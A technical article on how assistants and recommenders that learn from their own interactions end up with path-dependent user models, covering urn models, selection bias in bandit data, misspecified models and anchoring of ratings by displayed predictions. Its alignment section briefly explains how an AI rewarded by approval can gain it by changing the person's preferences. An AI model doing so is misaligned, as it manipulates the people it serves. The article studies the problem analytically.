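# Path dependence in user models learned from interaction data

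## The loop between an assistant and the person it learns from

A system that learns about a person from their behaviour can reach different conclusions about the same person depending on the order of their early interactions, or on chance events in them. This is called *path dependence*. It arises because the system learns in a loop. The system acts, the person responds, and the system learns from the response and acts again, so its earlier actions shape some of the data it learns from later. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that people see, learn in this way, as do chatbots that remember their users and robots that adjust to the people they help. Here, *assistant* means any system that acts towards a person, records the response and learns from it.

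Suppose a chatbot has to find out whether someone wants short or long answers. Its *user model* is its estimate of what the person wants, believes or will do. Here, it could be a single number, the probability that the person prefers a short answer. The *user state* is the person's actual tastes, beliefs, habits and skills at a given time, which the user model is meant to estimate. The *policy* is the rule the assistant uses to choose its next action from what it has recorded, such as "answer briefly with a probability equal to the current estimate". The *interaction log* is the ordered record of the assistant's actions and the person's responses, such as a short answer and a thank-you, then a long answer and a request to shorten it.

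Current designs store more than one number about the user. *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory method for agents that run on large language models (LLMs), stores beliefs about the user rather than pieces of past conversation, and revises them at each interaction. The paper's examples illustrate the difficulty of revising them correctly. When a user moves house, the new delivery address should replace the old one, but a gift for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste.

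Data are *endogenous* when the learner's own actions affect how the data are generated, and *exogenous* otherwise. A person's reaction to an answer whose length the chatbot picked is endogenous, while a form about answer length that they filled in before ever using the chatbot is exogenous. A related idea is *independent samples*, which are observations that all come from one fixed distribution, with none affecting another, like rolls of a single die.

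Much of machine learning assumes independent samples. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases that matter, a model's average error on the examples is an unbiased estimate of its average error on those cases. With enough data, the learner then ends up close to the best model available to it. Recommendation logs do not meet this condition. Chen and colleagues call them observational rather than experimental, since people react to what the system showed them and also choose what to rate. More data of the same kind does not correct the problem, because the learner is still converging on the wrong distribution.

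### Four steps and three routes of influence

At time $t$, the assistant takes action $a_t$ and the person gives response $y_t$. The user state is $\theta_t$, and the history $h_t$ is everything in the log so far. One turn of the loop has four steps.

1. The policy $\pi$ picks an action from the history: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The chatbot gives a short answer or a long one.
2. The person responds, in a way that depends both on their state and on the action: $y_t \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta_t, a_t)$.
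3. The user state may move, and the action may be part of the reason: $\theta_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid \theta_t, a_t)$.
4. The assistant adds the pair $(a_t, y_t)$ to the log, refits its user model and acts again from the longer history $h_{t+1}$.

Recommender research has long treated steps 1, 2 and 4 as a cycle. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), for example, traces how past ratings shape the next recommendations, which shape the next ratings. Step 3 follows *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), where $\theta$ is a person's whole cognitive state, including anything that affects how they evaluate what the AI does. The next $\theta$ depends on the current one and on the AI's action. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds a separate variable for how the system presents information, frames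 options or asks for input, because designers and institutions make these choices, while the policy selects $a_t$. The simpler notation above treats these choices as part of the action.

The assistant influences the log at each of the first three steps. At step 1, its action determines which responses can be observed. A chatbot that has given only short answers has no record of how the person responds to long ones. This distortion is a *selection effect*, and it can occur even if every recorded response is sincere. At step 2, the action affects the response itself. A person shown three paragraphs and asked whether the length was right may say yes, but might also have said yes to five. This shift of the recorded response towards what the assistant displayed or suggested is an *anchoring effect*, and it can occur without any change in the person's tastes. At step 3, the action affects the person.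 After a year of short answers, someone may have learned to ask narrower questions, for which short answers are better. The log then accurately records a preference that the assistant helped to form.

Step 4 turns these influences into a loop. If the chatbot chose the length of every answer by tossing a coin, an early accident in the log could not affect its later actions, although it might still affect the person. Real policies respond to the log, sometimes very quickly. In February and March 2022, Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, ran automated profiles that each watched 20 videos in a row from a popular children's channel, and classed every recommendation by whether the separate YouTube Kids service also carried the video. At the start, 93.7% of the recommendations were not for children. For the profiles on the children's channels, that share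 settled at 41.5%, and most of the change occurred within the first three videos. The share did not shift for control profiles that watched random videos from the welcome page. Because bots have no tastes, the experiment isolates the effect of the log on the recommendations and does not show how people would have responded to them.

Some log entries don't respond to anything the assistant offered, because people also search and type requests of their own. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) includes similar behavior in its simulated recommender, whose users sometimes choose by their own preferences from the items they know. Unprompted entries are closer to exogenous data than clicks on recommendations are, though in practice a person may have learned of the items from earlier recommendations.

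### Correlation, outside change and path dependence

Observations can depend on one another even when the assistant has no influence on them. For example, someone might want short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk, and stay on the same device from one question to the next nine times out of ten. Neighbouring entries in the log are then strongly correlated, but over a long period the person still wants short answers half the time, whichever device they started on. An observer can still learn this proportion correctly, but the correlation means it takes longer.

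The user state may also change for outside reasons. For example, a person who liked long answers in spring might want short ones by autumn because a new job leaves less time for reading. An assistant that pools data from the two seasons will be wrong about both, but the change would have happened regardless of the assistant.

In a thought experiment, the assistant starts over with the same person and the same outside events, but its early random choices turn out differently. If the original and restarted runs settle on different user models, the process is path dependent. These cases are not path dependent, because both runs end at one half with the phone user and at "short" with the new job.

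Page (2006) formalizes this distinction in *Path Dependence*. A process is *outcome-dependent* if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and *equilibrium-dependent* if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened before. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. Suppose a chatbot aims for variety, so that each short answer makes the next one more likely to be long. Every choice depends on earlier ones, but the share of short answers always returns to one half because a surplus of either style raises the chance of the other. To show the kind of path dependence that matters for a user model, one therefore has to show that the learning would have settled in a different place if the assistant had acted differently, not just that its past actions affected its next one.

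### The Pólya urn

The standard example of a process that does settle in different places is an urn scheme that George Pólya and a co-author introduced in 1923, partly as a model of contagion. The urn starts with one ball marked "short" and one marked "long". At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind. The first draw is equally likely to be "short" or "long". If it is "short", the urn then holds two short balls and one long, so the chance of a second "short" is 2/3. If the second draw is also "short", the chance of a third is 3/4.

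The urn can also describe an assistant, with each acceptance of a style adding a ball. The assistant offers each style in proportion to how often the person has accepted it, counting one imaginary acceptance of each at the start. The person has no preference and accepts every offer. This involves no malice or carelessness, since giving people more of what they have accepted is an ordinary idea of personalisation. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) shows that a published recommendation model, reduced to one user and two items, follows exactly this rule at one setting of its popularity parameter.

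The distribution of the outcome takes only a few lines. Consider any particular sequence of $n$ offers of which $k$ are short. Whatever the order, the numbers of short balls present at the short draws run through $1, 2, \dots, k$, the numbers of long balls at the long draws run through $1, 2, \dots, n-k$, and the totals in the urn run through $2, 3, \dots, n+1$. The sequence therefore has probability

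$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ sequences with $k$ short offers, and multiplying this count by the probability of each sequence gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$ from 0 to $n$. After a hundred offers, the log is therefore as likely to contain no short offers as fifty.

As the draws continue, the share of short balls in each urn approaches a limit that varies randomly from urn to urn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives a general theorem, which implies that the limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for an urn that starts with one ball of each kind. A fifth of people with no preference therefore end with a record that is at most 20% short, and another fifth with one that is at least 80% short, so 40% end with a record at least 80% one-sided.

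If the assistant instead tossed a fair coin for every offer, about 96% of its users would have between 40 and 60 short answers on record after a hundred offers. With the urn, about 21% do. The difference comes from early luck. Someone whose first offer happens to be short has a three-in-four chance of ending up with a record that permanently leans towards short answers. The thousandth offer moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Averaged over many users, the share of short answers is one half under both policies, so a company that looked only at the total would see no sign of a problem.

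Page would object to calling this path dependence, because he keeps that term for processes in which the order of past events can matter as well as their counts. In the urn only the counts matter, so three shorts followed by a long leave the same urn as a long followed by three shorts. The distinction is sound, and it affects how one would test for each kind of process. For user models, though, the wider usage, which covers the effects of chance as well as order, seems more useful. If chance events have made a person's record inaccurate, it doesn't help that person that the same events in another order would have made it equally inaccurate.

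Whether a process freezes, balances or runs to an extreme depends on how strongly it reinforces and what it forgets. Le Merrer and colleagues analyse a recommender that offers two types of video in proportion to their share of the last ten the user watched, to users who always accept. Eventually all ten are of one type, the chance of offering the other falls to zero, and the user is offered only that type from then on. Because the memory is so short, this happens to every user, and the shares do not settle at scattered values. In the urn, neither style dies out because no ball is ever discarded.

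In the urn model, the person accepted every short answer and every long one, so an assistant that divided acceptances by offers would find a rate of 100% for both styles and could correctly conclude that the person had shown no preference between them. An assistant that counted only acceptances could mistake the result for a fixed taste, because a record of accepted styles alone looks the same in both cases. Dividing by offers corrects only for selection, not for responses that the offer itself has shifted or for a person who has come to like what they kept getting.

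### Why alignment methods depend on this

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and most of its methods begin by inferring what people want from what they do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of tuning chatbots, trains a model on people's choices between outputs. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, observe that systems which adapt to a user increasingly treat the user's behaviour as ground truth about underlying preferences. This practice usually also assumes that the behaviour is evidence about something the system did not cause. That assumption can fail at each of the first three steps of the four-step loop.

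Ordinary accuracy checks may not expose the failure. Suppose an analyst in the urn model predicts that each user's next accepted answer will be in the style that dominates their record. In the long run, these predictions will be right three times in four on average, even though none of these users has a preference, because the same policy is still making the offers. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, 2017) identified the corresponding problem in live recommenders, which engineers retrain on data that the recommender has already influenced. Testing on held-back data of this sort favours systems that resemble the one that produced the data.

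Once the user state can change, the error also affects the system's incentives. Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume static preferences can implicitly reward an AI for influencing people's preferences in ways they may not want. This can happen without anyone intending it. If an assistant is judged by the person's approval, and its actions can change the person's standards of approval, then it can succeed by changing those standards.

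The loop can also run through a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes language models that learn beliefs from human data, reinforce those beliefs in what they generate and then absorb them again from their users. This makes it harder to treat any data as exogenous, since behaviour that one assistant did not influence may still have been shaped by another. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that retaining older data, filtering out synthetic text or commissioning new human data can keep a training set clean without making the behaviour behind it independent again. The extent of the problem is uncertain, because most of the studies they review measure willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on an AI for important decisions.

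## When the assistant chooses what it observes

We can isolate the selection effect by assuming that the user state $\theta$ never changes and that each response depends only on $\theta$ and the action that prompted it. The assistant then influences which questions the person answers, but not the person or the sincerity of their answers. Under two conditions, this influence does not impair what an analyst can infer from the log. Most practical problems come from methods and situations that don't meet those conditions.

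### Why the policy drops out

The probability of a whole log is the product of the probabilities of its entries, each given everything before it. Every turn contributes two factors, one for the policy's choice of action and one for the person's response. For a log of $n$ turns,

$$p(a_1,y_1,\dots,a_n,y_n\mid\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid\theta,a_t).$$

The first product does not contain $\theta$, because the policy's only input is the history, which is already in the log. The probability of the log, viewed as a function of $\theta$ with the log held fixed, is called the *likelihood*. When we compare two values of $\theta$ by dividing their likelihoods, the policy terms cancel. They also cancel in Bayesian inference, which multiplies the likelihood by a *prior* (a distribution for $\theta$ before seeing the log) and rescales the result to sum to one.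 The rescaling removes any factor that is the same for every $\theta$.

Suppose a chatbot gives a person three short answers, and they accept the first two and reject the third. It then gives a long answer, which they accept. One hypothesis is that this person accepts 80% of short answers and 40% of long ones, and another is that they accept half of each. The response terms multiply to $0.8\times0.8\times0.2\times0.4=0.0512$ under the first hypothesis and $0.5^4=0.0625$ under the second, so the responses are about 1.2 times as likely under the second. If a coin chose each style, the policy terms multiply both numbers by 1/16. If the chatbot instead repeats an accepted style nine times in ten and always switches after a rejection, they multiply both by about 0.4. The ratio between the hypotheses is the same under either policy. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable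 Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, prove this for any *bandit algorithm*, a procedure that divides trials among several options and usually shifts them towards the options that have done well.

The entries in such a log are not independent samples, since every action depends on earlier responses. Educational testing has dealt with the same problem for decades. An adaptive test gives harder questions to people who are doing well, while its statistical model assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another given their ability. Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, observe that the usual definition of this assumption seems to give wrong probabilities for adaptive tests, and resolve the paradox by adding notation for how the test selects its questions. Van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023) give a minimal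 example in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*. Everyone answers question A, then those who got it wrong answer B and those who got it right answer C, so anyone who answered B must have got A wrong. Only four patterns of answers can occur, compared with twelve if two of the three questions had been picked at random. Dependence between records is still not a bias in itself, because each answer remains sound evidence about the person's ability, and multiplying the probabilities of the answers still gives the right likelihood up to a constant.

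The cancellation requires the policy to choose using only the recorded history and, if needed, random numbers unrelated to the person. It also requires the response model $P$ to be correct, meaning that it gives the true probabilities at some value of $\theta$. Suppose an operator sets long answers for everyone with a law firm's email address but does not log the address. This breaks the first requirement, because the choice of style now carries information about the person that the response terms leave out. In *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, Mislevy and Wu (1996) examine whether an analyst can ignore the reason some answers are missing in several kinds of test. In an adaptive test, the recorded answers explain why others are missing. Skipped questions, time limits and a free choice of tasks need more care, because which answers are missing may then depend on ability in ways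 that the recorded answers do not capture.

Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, work through the argument for online experiments that a company may stop early depending on the results. The stopping rule contributes a factor to the likelihood that does not involve the unknown effect, so the Bayesian estimate is the same as it would be for exogenous data. They also warn that such estimates are highly sensitive to the choice of prior. This matters for user models, since the prior largely determines the estimate for a person with only four entries in the log. They therefore learn the prior from many experiments together, by finding the distribution of effects that makes all the results most probable. They show that this works even if the analyst wrongly treats the data as exogenous, and apply it to 61 experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS,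 whose stopping rules are not public. A shortcut that skips the prior and derives the estimates from the distribution of observed averages can give biased answers on the same kind of data. An assistant with many users could presumably learn its prior over tastes the same way, as long as it is reasonable to treat those tastes as draws from one distribution.

### Averages that come out too low

Likelihood methods start from the log that occurred. Many everyday statistical methods instead evaluate how an estimate would behave across all the logs that might have occurred, and this does depend on the policy. Van Rijn and colleagues take the distinction from Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data, which sets a stricter requirement for the second kind of inference, that the gaps must not depend on the recorded data either. An assistant that learns as it goes violates this requirement because it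 uses the recorded data to choose what to observe next.

Suppose people accept an option half the time. The assistant tries it once with each person, and a second time only with those who accepted. Half of the people reject it the first time, so their observed acceptance rate is 0. A quarter accept twice, for a rate of 1, and a quarter accept and then reject, for a rate of 0.5. The average of these rates is $0.25+0.125=0.375$, below the true 0.5. The average is too low because people who happened to accept get a second trial, which tends to lower their rate, while people who happened to reject get no second trial that could raise theirs.

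Pooling everyone's responses avoids the error here. For every hundred people, the assistant makes 150 offers and receives 75 acceptances, a rate of 0.5. Pooling works only because everyone in the example has the same taste. If half the people accept 20% of the time and the other half accept 80% of the time, the second group receives most of the repeat offers, and the pooled rate is 0.56.

A Bayesian estimate with the right prior avoids this problem using the same logs. Suppose people's acceptance rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best estimate of a person's rate is then 1/3 after a single rejection, 3/4 after two acceptances and 1/2 after one of each. Across the population, these estimates average 0.5, the true mean, while the raw acceptance rates average 0.417.

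Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the expected average result for every option is at or below its true mean if the procedure that collects the data meets two conditions. First, if the procedure picks an option at some average result, it would also pick that option at a higher average, other things being equal. Second, when it passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. The expected average is strictly below the true mean if the number of times an option is tried depends on its own results. Several standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions, including ones that deliberately explore.

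For a case small enough to calculate, they take two yes-or-no options with true rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The procedure tries each once and gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to option 1 if they tie. The average for option 1 then has a bias of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2,$$

which is about −0.06 if both rates are one half. Their simulations with noisier responses gave larger errors. With true means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, the averages after eight trials were too low by 0.25 to 0.29, depending on the algorithm. That is at least as large as the difference between the two options.

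This is compatible with the "winner's curse", in which the option that currently looks best tends to look better than it is. Luck helps decide which option leads in a given run, so the leader's average is usually too high. But the leader varies between runs, and any particular option's average, taken over all runs, is too low.

The direction of the bias depends on which decision the results influence. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain that sampling promising options more often pushes averages down, while stopping once the results look good pushes them up. If the assistant in the example had stopped after an acceptance and tried again after a rejection, the average of the per-person rates would have been 0.625 instead of 0.375.

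### Models of the wrong shape

Even though the policy terms cancel, a misspecified user model can still depend on which answers the assistant chose to give. Let $x$ be the amount of detail in an answer, from 0 to 10, and suppose a person accurately reports a satisfaction of $-(x-5)^2$, which is highest for a medium amount of detail. The assistant wrongly assumes that satisfaction is linear in $x$. If its early answers had $x$ near 2, the fitted line has a slope of about +6, and the model describes someone who always wants more detail. If they had $x$ near 8, the slope is about −6, and the model describes the same person as always wanting less.

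More data from the same region only makes the assistant more confident in its line. For answers spread symmetrically around a level $m$, the best-fitting slope is $10-2m$, so the estimate depends on where the assistant looked as well as on the person. The line also extrapolates badly. When fitted to answers at levels near 2, it predicts a satisfaction of about 27 at level 8. The true value there is −9, and the highest possible value at any level is 0.

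The policy terms still cancel in this example. But when no line is correct, the best-fitting line depends on where the data lie, which the policy determines. Choosing the level of detail at random over the whole scale would give a slope of zero in every run, and the assistant would conclude that the person doesn't care about detail. Randomisation removes the dependence on early choices but does not correct the model. If the assistant fitted a curve of the right shape, it would find the same peak at 5 from answers near 2 or near 8, given enough answers with some variation in their detail.

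### People who know more than the assistant

In many systems the assistant only makes suggestions, and the person picks among them using knowledge that isn't logged. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) studies a platform that shows the average rating of each of $K$ items as its score. Each new user adds a private preference for each item to its score, picks the item with the highest total and rates it honestly.

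In the simplest version, each user has a probability $p$ of particularly liking any given item, which adds 1 to its value for them. With 100 items and $p=1/50$, the 2% of users who particularly like the top-ranked item choose it, as do the roughly 13% who particularly like none of the items and follow the ranking. About 2 in 15, or 13%, of the people who rate it therefore particularly like it, and its average rating settles near its quality plus 0.13. A lower-ranked item attracts only people who particularly like it, so its average settles at its quality plus 1. It can therefore overtake the leader even if its quality is as much as 0.87 lower.

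Schmit and Riquelme prove that the platform never learns to rank the best two items correctly if their quality differs by less than $(1-p)^K/\big((1-p)^K+p\big)$. The average loss per user stays above some fixed amount however many ratings come in. Bandit algorithms that balance exploration carefully have the same problem because they also rely on average ratings. The first condition of the factorisation fails because part of the user state helps decide which item gets a rating, so the selection terms contain $\theta$ and no longer cancel. The same difficulty arises when people taking a test choose their own tasks.

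One remedy they suggest is to ask users how an item compared with their expectations, since this comparison removes the effect of the private preference that led users to choose it. They did not test this with real users, and a platform that only records clicks cannot use it.

### Options that never get a second chance

An assistant can also stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. If it drops any option after one rejection, a person who accepts an option nine times in ten has a 65% chance of losing that option within the first ten offers, and will certainly lose it eventually.

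Less drastic rules can have the same effect. Suppose that someone accepts 80% of short answers and 60% of long ones. The assistant tries each style once, then always uses whichever has the higher average acceptance so far. With probability $0.2\times0.6=0.12$, the person rejects the short answer and accepts the long one. The average for short answers is then 0, while the average for long answers can fall but never reach 0, so 12% of such people permanently get the style they like less. Others get stuck with long answers later, when a rejection lowers the average for short answers and the average for long answers happens to stay above it.

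Better statistical methods cannot recover information that is missing from the log. Starting from a uniform prior, a Bayesian estimate of how often this person accepts short answers would stay at 1/3, with a wide margin of uncertainty that is correct for a single observation. Inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to responses to actions the policy rarely takes, does not help once the policy has stopped giving short answers.

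In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a greedy procedure, which always picks the option with the best average so far, still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 trials because it had abandoned options with unlucky results after the first few trials. A version that picked at random one time in ten had almost no bias in long runs.

Users with different tastes can do some of this exploring for the assistant. Schmit and Riquelme show that if ratings are unbiased and private preferences vary enough, users with unusual tastes keep trying low-ranked items, and the platform's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. But this relies on pooling many people's ratings to learn an item's quality. An assistant learning what one person wants has to rely on that person's occasional departures from its suggestions.

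### Accuracy on the assistant's own selection

Imagine a music service with 100 songs that plays a listener only the 20 it ranks highest. The listener likes 18 of them, so the service's accuracy in the log is 90%. It predicts that the listener would dislike the other 80, but they would like 40 of them. Its accuracy is therefore 50% on those songs and 58% over the whole catalogue. Holding back part of the log for testing wouldn't reveal the lower accuracy, because the log covers only the 20 songs the service played.

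The same problem affects comparisons between systems. Chaney points to MovieLens, a film website whose ratings are widely used to test recommenders. The site makes its own recommendations by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of other people with similar records, so collaborative filtering methods will probably look better on its data than on data from elsewhere.

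Selected data can also be poor training data. Schmit and Riquelme simulated 100 items and 20,000 ratings, and trained the same type of model on data from different sources. The model trained on ratings of randomly assigned items recommended almost as well as one that knew the true values, but the model trained on items users had chosen with the help of perfect recommendations did little better than no recommendations at all. In a second simulation, with 2,000 users and 500 items, the data from perfect recommendations remained almost useless even after they removed the users' private preferences from the ratings. A good recommender mostly collects ratings of items that suit people, so a model trained on those ratings has little chance to learn which items don't suit them.

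Measures of uncertainty also fail if they assume independent samples. When an algorithm compares two identical options, one will often look worse early on by chance. The algorithm then samples that option less, which "freezes" its average at too low a value, as Li and colleagues put it. The other option's average keeps moving towards its true value, so the gap between them looks like a real difference. In one of their simulations, a standard test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 10.8% of the time.

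They also simulated a study based on a real online experiment that compared six versions of a message about exam stress. With Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, an uncorrected analysis needed about 2,800 participants and had a false alarm rate of 7.2%. Their correction reruns the same algorithm many times on simulated data with no real differences, to measure how large a gap chance alone produces. The correction brought the rate back to 5% but raised the number of participants needed to about 4,200, while assigning messages evenly at random needed only about 900. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) reports that confidence intervals from ordinary regression are also invalid on bandit data, and uses suitable weights to make them valid.

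### Effects across many users

When one model serves many people, selection can make their behaviour more alike even if their tastes don't change. Chaney simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences, who tended to choose items near the top of a ranked list. The simulations compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system given every user's true preferences. In one condition, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it retrained after every round for 90 rounds, on data that included the effects of its own recommendations.

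The measure was the overlap between each user's choices and those of the most similar other user, compared with the overlap under the ideal system. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and it kept growing without a matching gain in how much users valued their choices. Users who did worse than under the ideal system also tended to have choices that overlapped more. The lack of gain may partly reflect the assumption that simulated users knew, on average, 98% of each item's value before choosing it, which left little useful information for a recommender to add.

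*The Diversity Paradox revisited* reports less uniform results. Its simulations start from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the Last.fm listening records of 366. They run eight recommenders for 24 simulated months with monthly retraining, and repeat each setting five times. The main variable is the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently. It takes five values from 0 to 1.

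The Amazon results broadly support Chaney. For three of the recommenders, the average overlap between users more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. For one of these, the Gini coefficient of item purchases rose from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0 means all items sell equally and 1 means a single item gets all the sales. On Last.fm, where users' records overlap much less to begin with, the overlap rose by at most 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it. How much a recommender makes people alike therefore seems to depend on the recommender and the catalogue, not only on whether it is retrained on its own data.

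The study also addresses the "diversity paradox", the finding that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied. Within each simulation, individual variety fell month after month. Higher adoption still generally went with more varied individual consumption at the end of the 24 months, strongly on Last.fm and weakly on Amazon, but the researchers conclude that this apparent gain comes from comparing only end points.

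That conclusion seems too strong. Variety fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody followed a recommendation. This is probably because the model of independent choice itself reinforces past choices, drawing 40% of a user's candidate items from what is currently popular and another 40% from what that user has consumed before. The recommender's effect is the difference in variety between adoption rates, and heavier use of recommendations mostly left individuals with more varied consumption.

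## When the assistant's output changes the recorded answer

Unlike a selection effect, which leaves each recorded answer sincere, an anchoring effect changes the answer itself. The policy terms in the likelihood still cancel, but a response model is wrong if it treats an answer given next to a suggestion as unaided.

### A formula for the pull

Let $s$ be a person's true liking for a film on a five-star scale, $p$ the rating that the assistant predicts and displays, and $y$ the rating the person then gives. A simple model of anchoring is

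$$y=s+\lambda(p-s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. At $\lambda=0$ the person ignores the prediction, and at $\lambda=1$ they repeat it. Suppose the person's true liking is 3, the assistant displays 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The person reports 4. An engineer who compares the prediction with the rating finds an error of one star, although the prediction was wrong by two.

Rearranging the formula gives $p-y=(1-\lambda)(p-s)$, so the measured error is the true error multiplied by $1-\lambda$. A stronger pull therefore makes an assistant look more accurate. With $\lambda=0.5$, an assistant that displays predictions 1.8 stars off has a measured error of 0.9 stars, so it scores better than one that hides its predictions and is one star off.

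Anchoring also slows learning. Suppose the person watches a series of films they like equally, and the assistant predicts each rating as the average of all earlier ones. Let $e_t=p_t-s$ be the true error of prediction $t$. Each new rating moves the average by $1/t$ of the gap between that rating and the prediction, and the gap is only $(1-\lambda)e_t$. Therefore

$$e_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{1-\lambda}{t}\right)e_t.$$

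The logarithm of each factor is close to $-(1-\lambda)/t$ when $t$ is large, and the sum of $1/t$ grows like $\ln t$, so the error shrinks in proportion to $t^{\lambda-1}$. Without anchoring, the first rating would correct the prediction completely. With $\lambda=0.5$, an initial error of two stars is still 0.11 stars after 100 ratings, and halving that takes a total of about 400 ratings. With $\lambda=0.9$, the error is still 1.2 stars after 100 ratings, and halving that takes a total of about 100,000.

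The assistant corrects its error slowly because its average still includes the ratings given alongside its worst predictions. An assistant that used only the latest rating would multiply its error by $\lambda$ with each new rating, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it would be within 0.002 stars after ten ratings. But real ratings also vary by chance, and that assistant's predictions would shift with every random variation.

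Averaging smooths out chance deviations in ratings, but anchoring gives the early ones more weight. If someone in a good mood gives the first film an extra star, the next prediction goes up and raises the ratings that follow. With $\lambda=0.5$, a chance deviation in the first rating affects later predictions about eleven times as much as an equal deviation in the hundredth, whereas in an ordinary average the two would count equally. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, the prediction still eventually approaches $s$. If the assistant started over with the same person, its prediction would approach the same value, so this kind of anchoring delays learning without making it path dependent.

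### How strong the pull is

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. When the system displayed no prediction, the new ratings were largely consistent with the old ones. When it displayed a prediction one point above or below a person's old rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction. People followed the prediction whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated predictions.

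Those participants were rating films from memory, so they may have relied on the prediction when they couldn't remember a film well. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) ruled out that explanation in three laboratory experiments. In the first two, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it. In the third, each participant rated jokes shown next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. Ratings moved towards the prediction in all three, and the shift grew linearly with the size of the manipulation, as in the formula. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so $\lambda$ probably differs between an assistant that people trust and one that they doubt. If people come to trust the assistant more because it appears accurate, the effect could strengthen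 over time.

In a 2019 follow-up, *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues built a working joke recommender and displayed some of its predictions one star too high and others one star too low. Across seven display formats, the average gap between the ratings in the two conditions ranged from 0.45 stars with a binary display to 0.80 with a precise number. Since the predictions had been moved two stars apart, these gaps correspond to a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.22 to 0.40. On jokes without a displayed prediction, the average rating differed from the average prediction by only 0.005 stars, which suggests that the display caused the shifts, not a badly fitted recommender.

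At $\lambda=0.3$, in the middle of that range, the measured error is 70% of the true error. An initial error of two stars would fall below 0.03 after 100 ratings, though averaging out chance variation would take about 2.5 times as many ratings as without anchoring. For star ratings of this kind, overstated accuracy is therefore a more serious problem than slow correction. A single laboratory exposure may also be a poor guide to how strongly an assistant influences someone who has used it for years.

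The formula assumes that a true liking exists before anyone asks about it. Adomavicius and colleagues describe people as constructing their preference when they give the rating, and on this view they construct it partly from the displayed prediction. The formula can still work if $s$ means the rating the person would have given without the display, which can be estimated on average from the jokes shown without predictions. It fails if a high prediction makes the joke funnier to the person. The rating would then accurately record a changed experience, and a single rating taken next to the prediction cannot show whether the prediction changed the experience or only the rating.

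### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Someone who knew $p$ and $\lambda$ could undo the shift by calculating $s=(y-\lambda p)/(1-\lambda)$. In the first example, this gives $(4-2.5)/0.5=3$. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested correcting ratings after people submitted them and found it very problematic, probably because the pull varies so much between users and items.

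Suppose two people both have a true liking of 3 and see a prediction of 5, but one has $\lambda=0$ and the other $\lambda=0.6$. They report 3 and 4.2, so the average error in their ratings is 0.6 stars. Correcting both with the average pull of 0.3 gives about 2.14 and 3.86. The mean is now exactly 3, but each person's value is off by about 0.86 stars, so the individual user models are less accurate on average than before the correction.

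Many datasets don't allow even this much, because they don't record the prediction the user saw. *The MovieLens datasets* (Harper and Konstan, 2015) describes each entry as a user, an item, a rating and a time. Preventing the problem, for example by asking for the rating before displaying the prediction, is easier than repairing it. The de-biasing study also recommends avoiding the bias when the system collects the rating.

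### Drafts and revisions

A language assistant rarely shows users a predicted rating, but its drafts can have a similar effect. Suppose someone wants a 300-word summary and the assistant writes 500 words. They ask for a shorter version and accept one of 400 words because it seems reasonable next to 500. If the first draft had been 150 words, the same person might have asked for a longer version and accepted 225. Both results fit the formula with $\lambda=0.5$ and the length of the first draft as $p$. An assistant that learned from the accepted lengths would estimate this person's preferred length as 400 words in the first case and 225 in the second.

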